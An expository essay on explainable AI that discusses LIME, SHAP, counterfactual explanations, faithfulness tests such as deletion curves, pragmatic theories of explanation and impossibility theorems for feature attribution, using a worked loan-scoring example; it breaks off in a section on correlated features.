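# How people use explanations of machine-learning models, and why their quality depends on context

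## Explanation methods and the criteria used to judge them

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to help people understand why a model gives the outputs it does. Many of the most accurate models, especially deep neural networks, compute their outputs from millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers have therefore devised explanation methods, which describe why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Researchers also need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 papers that each proposed a way to measure explanation quality without human participants. They sorted the measures into 41 groups and noted that few come with a threshold for what counts as good.

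A model small enough to check by hand helps to keep the methods apart. Suppose a lender scores each applicant as

0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.2 × years in job

and approves anyone with a score of 0 or more. The units are arbitrary; the average applicant has 1 of each and scores 0.4. One applicant has an income of 0, a debt of 2 and 1 year in the job. That makes a score of −0.4, and the lender refuses the loan.

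### Kinds of explanation

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods for explaining a single output by whether they identify the most important feature, the most important training example, or the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output.

Feature attributions give each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. When the input is an image, the features are pixels or patches and the scores form a heatmap. Researchers have studied this type of explanation more than any other. An example-based explanation shows a loan applicant past cases that shaped the model or resemble the present one. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different output, such as "with two more years in your job you would have got the loan". Designers of counterfactuals want this change to be small, but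 they also have other aims. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists several, including altering few features, leaving alone what a person cannot change and describing a realistic case, and observes that many of these aims conflict.

These replies are all local explanations because they concern a single decision. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example through a simpler model trained to imitate it. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) includes a level between the two, the cohort, where the explanation holds for a subgroup of cases.

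Post hoc explanations are computed after training, for a model that nobody built to be readable. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as the loan formula, which is simple enough for people to read the decision rule directly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests several families of interpretable models, including decision trees of limited depth, short mathematical formulas found by search, and additive models, in which a reader can plot and inspect the effect of each feature separately. The literature often blurs the two approaches, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes review papers for having "universally failed" to separate explaining a black box from designing a model that needs no such explanation.

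Models with a readable form can still be hard to understand, though. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that a linear model with very many features, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even the weights of a small linear model can mislead. For example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes information about old age, infancy and weak immunity.

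### LIME and SHAP

The two best-known attribution methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In their general form, both require only running the model on selected inputs.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME makes copies with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original and limiting how many words the formula can use. The coefficients of those words are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and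 "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP starts from the model's average output, the best guess when nothing is known about the case. It reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. Since the size of a change can depend on the order, a feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. This is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output, a property that Lundberg and Lee (2017) stressed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called local accuracy. They also proved that only one set of additive scores has this property together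 with two others they thought desirable. Exact calculation soon takes too much computation as the number of features grows, so in practice SHAP relies on approximations. One of them, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a different rule for weighting the copies.

For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score simplifies to its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

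| Feature | Weight | Average applicant | Refused applicant | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Debt | −0.3 | 1 | 2 | −0.3 |
| Years in job | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores sum to −0.8, which is the gap between the refused applicant's −0.4 and the average 0.4.

### The basic criteria

Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. It has more measures than any other criterion; 18 of the 41 groups of measures that Dembinsky and colleagues drew up assess it directly. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists it first among twelve criteria compiled from earlier work.

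An explanation can be faithful to the part of a model it describes and still leave out most of the model, so Liao and colleagues treat coverage as a separate criterion. An explanation has good coverage if it includes all the components behind an output, or if it applies to many outputs. They call this "completeness", which is confusing because other papers use that word for the sum-to-output property. Dembinsky and colleagues use "coverage" in a much weaker sense, to mean that the method returns some explanation for every case.

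Stability is how little an explanation changes between similar cases, or between repeated runs on the same case. Stability between runs matters for LIME because its copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later demonstrated several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations and warned against overlooking them. Stability between similar cases is less clearly desirable. Liao and colleagues note that if the model treats two near-identical applicants differently, a faithful explanation must also differ.

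Comprehensibility is how easily a person understands the explanation, so it depends on the reader. Liao and colleagues hold that the best way to measure it is to record people's answers, speed or opinions. The LIME paper had already noted that practitioners may be able to understand a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while lay people may prefer a short list of weighted features.

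Simulatability has two senses. Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Anyone can do this by hand for the loan formula. Other researchers use the word for how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on new cases. This second sense is close to faithfulness, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relays the view that it is a special case of faithfulness, with a human or a language model as the predictor. But an explanation can be faithful without helping anyone predict the model's behavior, for example if it is perfectly accurate but nobody can follow it.

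### The deletion test

The usual way to put a number on faithfulness is to remove what the explanation marks as important and watch the output. The reasoning is that if those features really drove the decision, the decision should collapse without them. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, set out the version now in wide use, for heatmaps of images:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability it gives to its predicted class, say "goldfish".
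2. Rank the pixels by their importance in the heatmap.
3. Set the top-ranked batch of pixels to zero, run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat with the next batch until the image is blank.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better because it means that the probability fell early. On ResNet50, a standard image network, Petsiuk and colleagues reported 0.108 for their own method, RISE, against 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM (which reads the network's internal activations) and 0.142 for a simple sliding window. A companion test, insertion, starts from a blurred image and restores the important pixels first, so a faster rise in probability is better.

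Petsiuk and colleagues wanted such a test because the existing practice was to compare heatmaps with regions that people had outlined. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, an accurate heatmap highlights the grass, and a human judge marks it down. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a person looking at a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Leaving people out of the evaluation is therefore a strength when the only question is whether an explanation matches the model.

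A model needs a value for every feature, so removing one means substituting another value, and the choice of substitute affects the test's result. For the refused applicant, a good ranking is one whose deletions raise the score fastest. SHAP ranks income first. If the tester substitutes average values, deleting income raises the score from −0.4 to 0.1, which reverses the decision, and deleting any other feature first raises it less. If the tester substitutes zeros, deleting income changes nothing because it was already zero, while deleting debt raises the score to 0.2. An explanation that ranked debt first would then do better than the SHAP scores, although the model and the applicant are the same.

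Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, filling with zeros favours one set of attribution methods (including RISE) and adding random noise favours another. When they ran more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images, the deletion ranking also depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images quite unlike those the network was trained on, where the network's behaviour may mean little. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that these tests can also mislead when two features carry the same information, because deleting one may leave the output unchanged even though the model uses it.

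Despite these problems, insertion and deletion curves are still common practice, according to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which tries two kinds of perturbation because the results are sensitive to such settings. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, the size of the deleted patches also mattered, as did whether the tester tracked the predicted class or the true one. *Position* (2026) applied the test to models that read DNA sequences and found that faithfulness varied considerably across methods and tasks. A deletion score is evidence about faithfulness under stated settings, and a small gap between two methods, such as 0.108 against 0.122, should not be given much weight unless it remains when the deleted parts of the input are replaced with something different.

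### Three levels of evaluation

The deletion test involves no people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) places such tests at the bottom of a three-level scheme that most later work has adopted.

Application-grounded evaluation is at the top, and it tests explanations with real users doing their real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors make diagnoses, the researcher gives it to doctors and counts their diagnostic errors. An important baseline is how well users do with explanations written by other people. These studies are slow and expensive, but success in one is direct evidence that the explanation helps users with the task.

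Human-grounded evaluation asks people, usually lay participants, to do simplified tasks. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Stefanowski describes a survey of the first kind, in which 148 respondents picked the best explanations of how networks recognised animals in photographs. The methods ProtoPNet and ACE received 1,045 and 763 points, and RISE received 643. RISE beat different methods on deletion, so the two results do not conflict. They also measure different things, because respondents who like a heatmap cannot tell whether it is faithful.

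The third level, functionally grounded evaluation, uses a formal measure as a stand-in for explanation quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the measure or the class of model. Researchers have mostly skipped that step. According to Stefanowski, automatic measures dominate the field, and a review he cites found that 97% of the papers it covered presented explanations as serving users, though most included no user study.

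Some researchers now try to make second-level evaluation as cheap as the third level by replacing the human participants with a language model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They had language models predict a text classifier's outputs on samples, exactly half of which the classifier had got wrong, so a language model that always gave the right answer would score 0.5. On several datasets the models scored above 0.7 with no explanation and no examples to learn from, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little in these cases. When the researchers hid the class names to block this shortcut, the "explanation" that worked best was one that only revealed those names.

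### What the loan scores leave open

The SHAP scores for the refused applicant are exact, and they add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. They give a full answer to someone who wants to know why this applicant scored below average. Income accounts for 0.5 of the shortfall and debt for 0.3.

The applicant, however, probably wants to know what to change. The score of 0 for "years in job" looks like advice to ignore it, yet two more years would raise the total from −0.4 to 0, which is enough for approval. Raising income by 0.8 or cutting debt by 1⅓ would have the same effect. The scores don't show which of these changes the applicant could make. An auditor checking whether the model uses job tenure would be wrong to read the 0 as a no, because the model gives tenure a weight of 0.2 for every applicant. The score is 0 because this applicant's tenure is average.

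Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, drew a similar distinction for images. One kind of heatmap shows what in the picture indicates a car. Another, computed from the model's sensitivity to small changes, shows what would make the picture more or less car-like. A heatmap of the first kind did better on their removal test, a forerunner of the one in *RISE*. That is a fair result for someone who wants to know what indicates a car, but it is little help in choosing a heatmap for someone who wants to know the effect of changing the picture.

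Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for every real task, a column for every explanation method, and in each cell the performance of people doing that task with that method. If one method did best on every task, researchers could choose it without asking who would use it. If the ranking changed between tasks, a measure computed without reference to any user or task could at best predict the ranking for some of them. Nobody has filled in the table, so it is not known whether explanations can be ranked without first naming a user and a task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also left open which formal measures suit which applications.

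## The argument that a good explanation depends on who asks and why

Long before anyone proposed filling in such a table, philosophers of science were arguing over whether an explanation can be good regardless of who receives it. Those who think it cannot reason roughly as follows:

1. An explanation is an answer to a question.
2. People ask the question because they don't understand something and need to understand it for some purpose.
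3. An answer is good to the extent that it closes that gap well enough for that purpose.
4. Gaps and purposes differ between people and between occasions.
5. The same explanation can therefore be good for one person and poor for another, and nobody can say how good it is without knowing who asked and why.

Premise 3 is the contentious one, because someone can agree that people have their own reasons for asking and still hold that the best answer is simply the correct one. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, imagines a boy in kindergarten who asks a biomedical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher gives him a recent scientific paper on chromosome 21. On the traditional view, the paper explains the condition perfectly well, and the boy just doesn't understand it. On a pragmatic view, which makes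 the audience part of what an explanation is, the researcher has explained badly.

### From why-questions to machine learning

Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon, who wrote some of the founding theories of scientific explanation, defended the traditional view. They regarded understanding as a psychological by-product that philosophers could leave to others. In the best-known challenge to this view, *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argued that the wording of the question doesn't settle what the speaker wants to know. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "why Adam and not someone else?" or "why the apple and not something else?" *Explanation's Many Contrasts* points out that "because he was hungry" is a good answer on some readings but not on others. It tells us why Adam ate, but not why he picked the apple.

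Interests also affect which cause people want to hear about. In an example van Fraassen borrowed, four people explain a fatal carriage accident differently, and all four may be right. A doctor puts the death down to bleeding, a lawyer to careless driving, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the turning.

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein focused on the act of explaining, which a speaker performs to make something understandable to an audience. A correct explanation may therefore still be a bad one if the audience cannot follow it.

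These arguments relied on invented cases, whereas Tim Miller's 2019 survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on research from psychology and other social sciences into how people ask for, select and judge explanations. Miller and two colleagues had already complained that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. In the survey, he adopted the psychologist Denis Hilton's idea that explaining always involves three elements, which Schuff, Adel and colleagues quote in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) as "Someone explains something to someone". Hilton also distinguished finding the cause from presenting it, and an explanation that identifies the right cause can still fail if it is presented badly. Schuff and colleagues found this problem in a separate experiment with heatmaps over text, where irrelevant details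 such as word length distorted how readers interpreted the highlighting.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argued that explainable AI should aim for understanding instead of explanation. Philosophers had traditionally required explanations to be true, which Páez thought impossible for the decisions of a black-box model. Understanding is a less demanding goal. For example, a subway map misrepresents the distances and the course of the tunnels, but passengers can still understand the network from it if the lines, stations and interchanges are correct. How much distortion is acceptable depends on what the map is for.

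Even so, Páez's first requirement for a simplified model of a black box is that it be as faithful as possible and completely open about its limitations. He also rejected the theories of van Fraassen and Achinstein for lacking "any sort of objectivity". In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) define explainability as a process that produces understanding in a particular group of people, given what those people already know. They argue that researchers should evaluate it by measuring that understanding.

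### Goodness as a gain in expected utility

"Good enough for the purpose" is vague, and Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, replaced it with a formula. Their listener knows that something happened but is unsure how the causes fit together, and so assigns a probability to each possibility. The listener also has a choice to make, and each option has a payoff under each possibility. An answer of the form "because of X" eliminates the possibilities in which X was not a cause. The listener updates the probabilities, also taking into account why the speaker gave this reason and not another, and then chooses. The definition is

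goodness = listener's expected utility with the explanation − listener's expected utility without it

where the payoffs are those of the world as it really is. If the result is negative, the speaker should have kept quiet.

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob also has a thatched roof and wonders whether to replace it. He considers four possibilities equally likely: that thatch alone causes such fires, that drought alone does, that it takes both, or that either is enough. In fact it takes both. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true, and each eliminates one possibility, so Bob learns the same amount from either. But only the answer about thatch is relevant to his decision.

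Replacing the roof has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of −1 if thatch can cause fires and 1 if it can't. Harding and colleagues model people as imperfect choosers, who are more likely to pick an option the better it looks but don't always pick the best one. If the parameter for this is set to 1 and Bob takes the words at face value, he replaces the roof with probability 0.62 after hearing nothing, 0.73 after hearing about the thatch, and 0.58 after hearing about the drought. The answer about the drought is true, but it harms Bob because it makes him think it more likely that drought alone caused the fire.

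In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) start from decision theory and arrive at a similar measure, the value of information. This is how much better the best possible decision-maker does with a piece of information than without it, averaged over possible states of the world.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray. Retraining the model removes the shortcut but carries a loss of 1, while leaving a shortcut in place carries a loss of 10. Without further information, leaving the model alone has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the developer should retrain, for a loss of 1. A truthful explanation that shows whether the model relies on a shortcut lets the developer retrain only when necessary. This reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the explanation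 is worth 0.8.

Harding and colleagues' formula gives the same figure on average, but all the value comes from the 80% of cases in which the model doesn't rely on the shortcut. In those cases, the explanation saves the whole cost of retraining. In the rest, it is worth 0 because the developer would have retrained anyway.

Other developers would get something different out of the same explanation:

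| Cost of retraining | Expected cost without the explanation | Expected cost with it | Worth of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (retrain) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 (leave the model alone) | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2 (leave the model alone) | 2 | 0 |

When retraining costs 12, it is never worthwhile, so the developer has no use for the explanation. The explanation is also worth 0 to someone who has no decision to make. But Harding and colleagues let the listener's goals be very abstract, so an explanation has some value to someone who is just curious about what would have changed an outcome.

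Guo and colleagues also proved a result that supports premise 2. An explanation computed from a model's input and output cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it contains no new information. Such explanations can help only people who fail to extract all the information from the input and output themselves, and people differ in what they miss.

Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments fits this. In the first, people were bad at spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little that they hadn't already noticed, and the effects ranged from −2 to 1 percentage points. The reanalysis illustrates the idea well but is a weak test of it, because it was done in hindsight and covers only two tasks, which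 used different explanations.

### Useful falsehoods

If usefulness is all that counts, a persuasive falsehood could be a good explanation. Kim asks why we shouldn't hypnotize oncologists if the aim is to make them trust an AI's diagnoses. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a similar objection in 1987, when they argued that van Fraassen had put so few limits on what counts as relevant that anything could explain anything.

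Part of the answer is that the formula counts the listener's utility. Hypnosis would serve the company that sells the diagnostic system, but the listener is an oncologist who wants to treat patients correctly. Similarly, if an explanation method reports "no shortcut" for every model, the developer who faces a retraining cost of 1 and believes the report will never retrain, and has an expected cost of 2 instead of 1. The explanation is worth −1, however convincing it is. Less extreme errors also reduce the value. A method that is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a shortcut, is worth 0.54 to this developer, who should ignore it if it is right less than about 69% of the time.

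That doesn't rule out every useful false explanation, though. For example, the developer for whom retraining costs 3 would normally leave the model alone. Suppose the model relies on the background of the images, but the developer is told that it relies on the logo. The developer collects new images without logos, which happen to have varied backgrounds as well, and retrains. This saves 7, so the false explanation gets an excellent score. Harding and colleagues avoid such cases in their examples by assuming that the speaker knows the truth and is trying to help, but the formula doesn't separately require the explanation to be true.

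Kim adds such a requirement. An explanation is good to the extent that the audience can answer relevant what-if questions, its content is reasonably accurate, and the audience doesn't get the answers right by luck. For example, a system might say it classified a bird as a cardinal rather than a scarlet tanager because the bird lacked black wings. Users who understand this should be able to say that black wings would have made "cardinal" less likely. The developer who was told about the logo would fail such a test, because removing the logo from an image would not change the output.

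I think this reply works, but it comes at a price.

Every explanation must now be accurate, whoever it is for. Kitcher and Salmon had raised the same problem for van Fraassen. They argued that any constraint strong enough to rule out absurd explanations would commit him to the view that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which he did not believe. Harding and colleagues accept such a constraint by requiring that "because" always cite a cause. All four people at the carriage accident meet this requirement, and which cause each should mention depends on what their listeners have to decide.

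### Can a user study detect a wrong explanation?

By contrast, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that without a formal definition of a correct explanation, researchers cannot rely on people to tell correct explanations from wrong ones.

Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also varies with age, so an accurate model uses age to correct the reading. Statisticians call age a suppressor variable in this case because it improves the prediction although it carries no information about the disease by itself. LIME and SHAP can give such a variable a high score, and a doctor who sees the score may conclude that age is a risk factor.

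The deletion test doesn't detect the mistake. In the simplest version, a model has two inputs, A and B. B is pure noise, and A is the quantity of interest minus B. The model recovers the quantity exactly by adding A and B. Deleting B makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that ranks B as important looks faithful.

A user study may not catch this problem either. Doctors who see the suppressor in one explanation after another may adjust their beliefs to match. They may also reject a correct explanation because it reflects a pattern that medicine hasn't discovered yet. As with the heatmaps of animals, people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, even if they like it.

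Measuring people's performance instead of their opinions is a better way to judge explanations, but it can still mislead. In the hotel-review experiment, LIME heatmaps improved accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted random words improved it by 7 (3 to 10). Someone who tested only the random heatmaps would have concluded that they were useful explanations.

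The same result suggests that including a deliberately meaningless explanation for comparison would help. Kim's what-if questions would also help, because researchers can check the answers by running the model. But a comparison on one task reveals only the errors that matter for that task, and what-if questions about a model ask what the model would do, not what would happen in the world. Haufe and colleagues warn, for example, that changing a symptom may change a model's diagnosis without curing the disease.

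Their own proposal is also less opposed to the pragmatic argument than it seems. It begins with finding out what users need to know, and they expect this to lead to several definitions of correctness. A regulator may want to know whether race or sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician whether a model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer which features are safe to remove. No single explanation answers all three questions. In the blood-pressure example, a high score for age is right for the developer, because the model's predictions depend on age, but wrong for a researcher looking for risk factors.

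Haufe and colleagues also concede that nobody can formally prove that a formal definition captures what users wanted, and they recommend settling this by consensus between disciplines. People therefore need a definition of correctness to judge whether an explanation is right, but they first have to choose the question that the explanation should answer.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

People often draw two conclusions from this. The weak claim is that faithfulness is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. The strong claim is that no criterion of quality holds across contexts.

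Faithfulness isn't sufficient, since an accurate explanation is no use to someone who cannot follow it. Whether it is necessary is more controversial. Guo and colleagues write that properties like faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding. They cite Páez, but he put fidelity first and gave up only strict truth. The random heatmaps show that something can improve decisions without being faithful, but by premise 1 they are a decision aid and not an explanation, because they don't answer any question about the model. The weak claim still holds if "faithful" means accurate in the respects that matter for the recipient's purpose, as the subway map is.

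Schuff and colleagues come close to the strong claim when they say that a definition of explanation quality can never be universal, but they assume that explanations are faithful and discuss only qualities that users can perceive. They also think that researchers can assess quality objectively within a group of similar users, so they do not consider it a matter of taste.

Taken literally, the strong claim is false. Guo and colleagues use a result by the statistician David Blackwell to identify cases in which one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. A report on the shortcut that is right 90% of the time is at least as good as one that is right 70% of the time, whatever retraining costs. This ranking holds only for reports on the same question and for users who make the best possible use of them. It also leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose method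 A detects every shortcut but raises a false alarm for 30% of sound models, while method B never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of shortcuts:

| Cost of retraining | Worth of method A | Worth of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The developer with cheap retraining should prefer A, and the developer with expensive retraining should prefer B, even though they have the same model and the same question. No single score can rank the two methods correctly for both developers. It follows that no criterion ranks every pair of explanations correctly for every user, which is a weaker version of the strong claim. The example doesn't show how often such reversals occur among the methods people actually use. If they are rare, a general-purpose score could still be a good guide.

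## What mathematical proofs show about general-purpose feature scores

Methods A and B in the retraining example were invented. In practice, people often use one set of SHAP scores to look for bugs, check for discrimination and advise refused applicants. Several groups have proved theorems about what people can learn about a model from such scores.

The best known of these proofs is in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024). It covers every attribution method that is linear and has the sum-to-output property. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two models. The sum-to-output property means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients scores a feature by averaging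 the model's slope for that feature along a straight line from a baseline case to the actual case, then multiplying the average by the change in the feature.

The theorem is that, for moderately rich classes of models, someone who sees only these scores can't infer how a model behaves any better than by random guessing. A class is moderately rich, roughly, if its models can behave one way near the case in question and another way farther away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

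### One score, any slope

A single feature is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9898 |

All three outputs rise from 0 to 1, so the score must be 1 each time under the sum-to-output property. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the third, which peaks at x = 0.75. Every model of the form (1 + c)x − cx² has a score of 1 and a slope of 1 − c at x = 1, so a score of 1 is compatible with any slope.

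The problem remains when a model has more features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, SHAP scores each feature from its own curve. In such a loan model with twenty other features, income would still score 1 with any of the three curves.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of a hypothesis test. A user applies some rule, which may involve chance, to the scores to decide whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of answering "raise" when that is right, and its specificity is its probability of answering "lower" when that is right. Each is taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "raise" with probability p has sensitivity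 p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1.

The scores of x and 3x − 2x² are identical, so any rule applied to them outputs "raise" with the same probability p for both models. The rule is correct for the first model with probability p and for the second with probability 1 − p, so its sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1. The theorem extends this result from one pair of curves to whole classes of models with many features.

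The limits shown by the proofs don't apply to the loan formula because it is linear. Dividing the refused applicant's income score (−0.5) by their income's distance from the average (−1) gives the income weight, 0.5. The same method works for debt, but not for years in the job, where the distance is 0. Someone who knows that a model is linear can learn a lot from its SHAP scores, but has little need for a post hoc explanation of it.

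### Three tasks and a direct way to do them

The theorem applies to three uses of feature scores. People use them to describe the model's local behaviour, as in the example, and to find spurious features, such as a watermark that an image classifier relies on. They also use them for recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision.

For spurious features, the scores can mislead in both directions. In the model 2x − x², the feature gets a score of 1 at x = 1, although small changes around that input have almost no effect on the output. In the model 4x − 4x², the feature gets a score of 0 because the output is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, but the output is 1 at x = 0.5, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from the score that the model ignores the feature.

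Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that understanding a black box "is not well defined without a concrete downstream task". Once the task is defined, they recommend running the model on the inputs that matter for it. For example, if a feature's value is 1, one run at 1.01 shows what an increase of 0.01 would do. They also prove that this brute-force approach can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

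The number of model runs needed to answer a direct query depends on the question. If an applicant asks about one specific raise in income, a single run gives the exact answer. If the applicant asks whether any raise up to some limit would help, the lender has to try many values, and can rule out the untested values between them only if it knows how quickly the model's output can change. Testing combinations of features multiplies the number of runs.

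Querying a model also provides information only about the model. A doctor can't use a query or a counterfactual to learn whether age is a risk factor for a disease. Haufe and colleagues list counterfactuals among the techniques that give importance to suppressor variables.

Another remedy is to choose the baseline to fit the question. With a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0, the model 3x − 2x² gets a score of 0. With a baseline of 0.99, it gets −0.0098, which has the right sign for someone interested in small changes. That score is the difference between two of the model's outputs, so choosing the baseline this way amounts to querying the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that they all rely on assumptions and recommends that researchers report the baseline and similar choices along with the scores.

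The theorem thus supports the claim that a task must be named, but it doesn't show that explanations can be judged only through user studies. Once someone has decided to ask whether a score correctly predicts the effect of a higher income, a computer can check this without anyone recruiting applicants. The theorem also doesn't address what the recipient knows or can follow, which is the other half of the usage context.

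### How often the scores mislead

"No better than random guessing" describes the worst case. A rule for inferring a model's behavior from its feature scores could be right about nearly every model people actually train and still not be guaranteed to work, because a few models with the same scores behave differently.

Estimating how often a feature's score and slope have opposite signs requires an assumption about which models are typical. Suppose models have the form ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on 0. The score and the slope at 1 then have opposite signs in about 10% of cases, but a different assumption would give a different figure. In experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the theorem also applies to neural networks on real data. These results don't give a general error rate for SHAP, which would depend on the model, the baseline and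 the question.

### When stability conflicts with recourse

The scores above fail because they compare the input with a distant baseline. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that even an attribution method designed for recourse will in general conflict with another common criterion, stability between similar cases.

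Suppose a model accepts values of at least 1 or at most −1 and refuses everything in between, and a person can change the feature by no more than 1. A useful score is positive for someone at 0.1, who can succeed only by raising the feature, and negative for someone at −0.1, who can succeed only by lowering it. If the score changes gradually between neighbouring cases, it must pass through 0. The person at 0 gets a score of 0 and concludes that changing the feature is pointless, even though a change of 1 in either direction would work.

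The example is artificial, but Fokkema and colleagues also give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and their result covers counterfactual explanations too. Their definition of recourse requires a utility function that describes which changes in the decision matter to the user. A method can avoid the conflict by returning several answers for the same case, here "go up" and "go down". This doesn't hurt a person looking for a way to get accepted, but a system that needs a single number for each feature can't use several answers.

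### Explanations other than feature scores

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to counterfactuals or rules. Günther and colleagues studied a wider range of local explanations and used a different standard, informativeness. They start with all the functions the model could be, given its general type and its output for one case. An explanation is informative if it narrows these to a less complex set, and they measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels. By this standard, an explanation that only repeats the model's output is completely uninformative, even though it is perfectly faithful.

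Slopes and counterfactuals are provably uninformative if all one knows is that the model is a smooth function, and SHAP is provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. In both cases, functions that produce the same explanation can behave in almost any way on other inputs. The explanations become informative when the model is known to be simple enough, for example when the trees have limited depth. Slopes can also be informative if the explanation is guaranteed to change only slowly within a stated distance of the case.

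Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations without such assurances are "meaningless" for auditing and regulation. That is reasonable, because an auditor needs to know how a model treats people in general. The conclusion is too strong for the refused applicant, though. "With two more years in your job you would have got the loan" is a fact about one point. An auditor can learn almost nothing from it about the rest of the model, but it may be all the applicant wants to know.

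### Ranking features that carry the same information

Correlated features cause a separate difficulty. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding a redundant feature can change the other features' scores even if no output changes.

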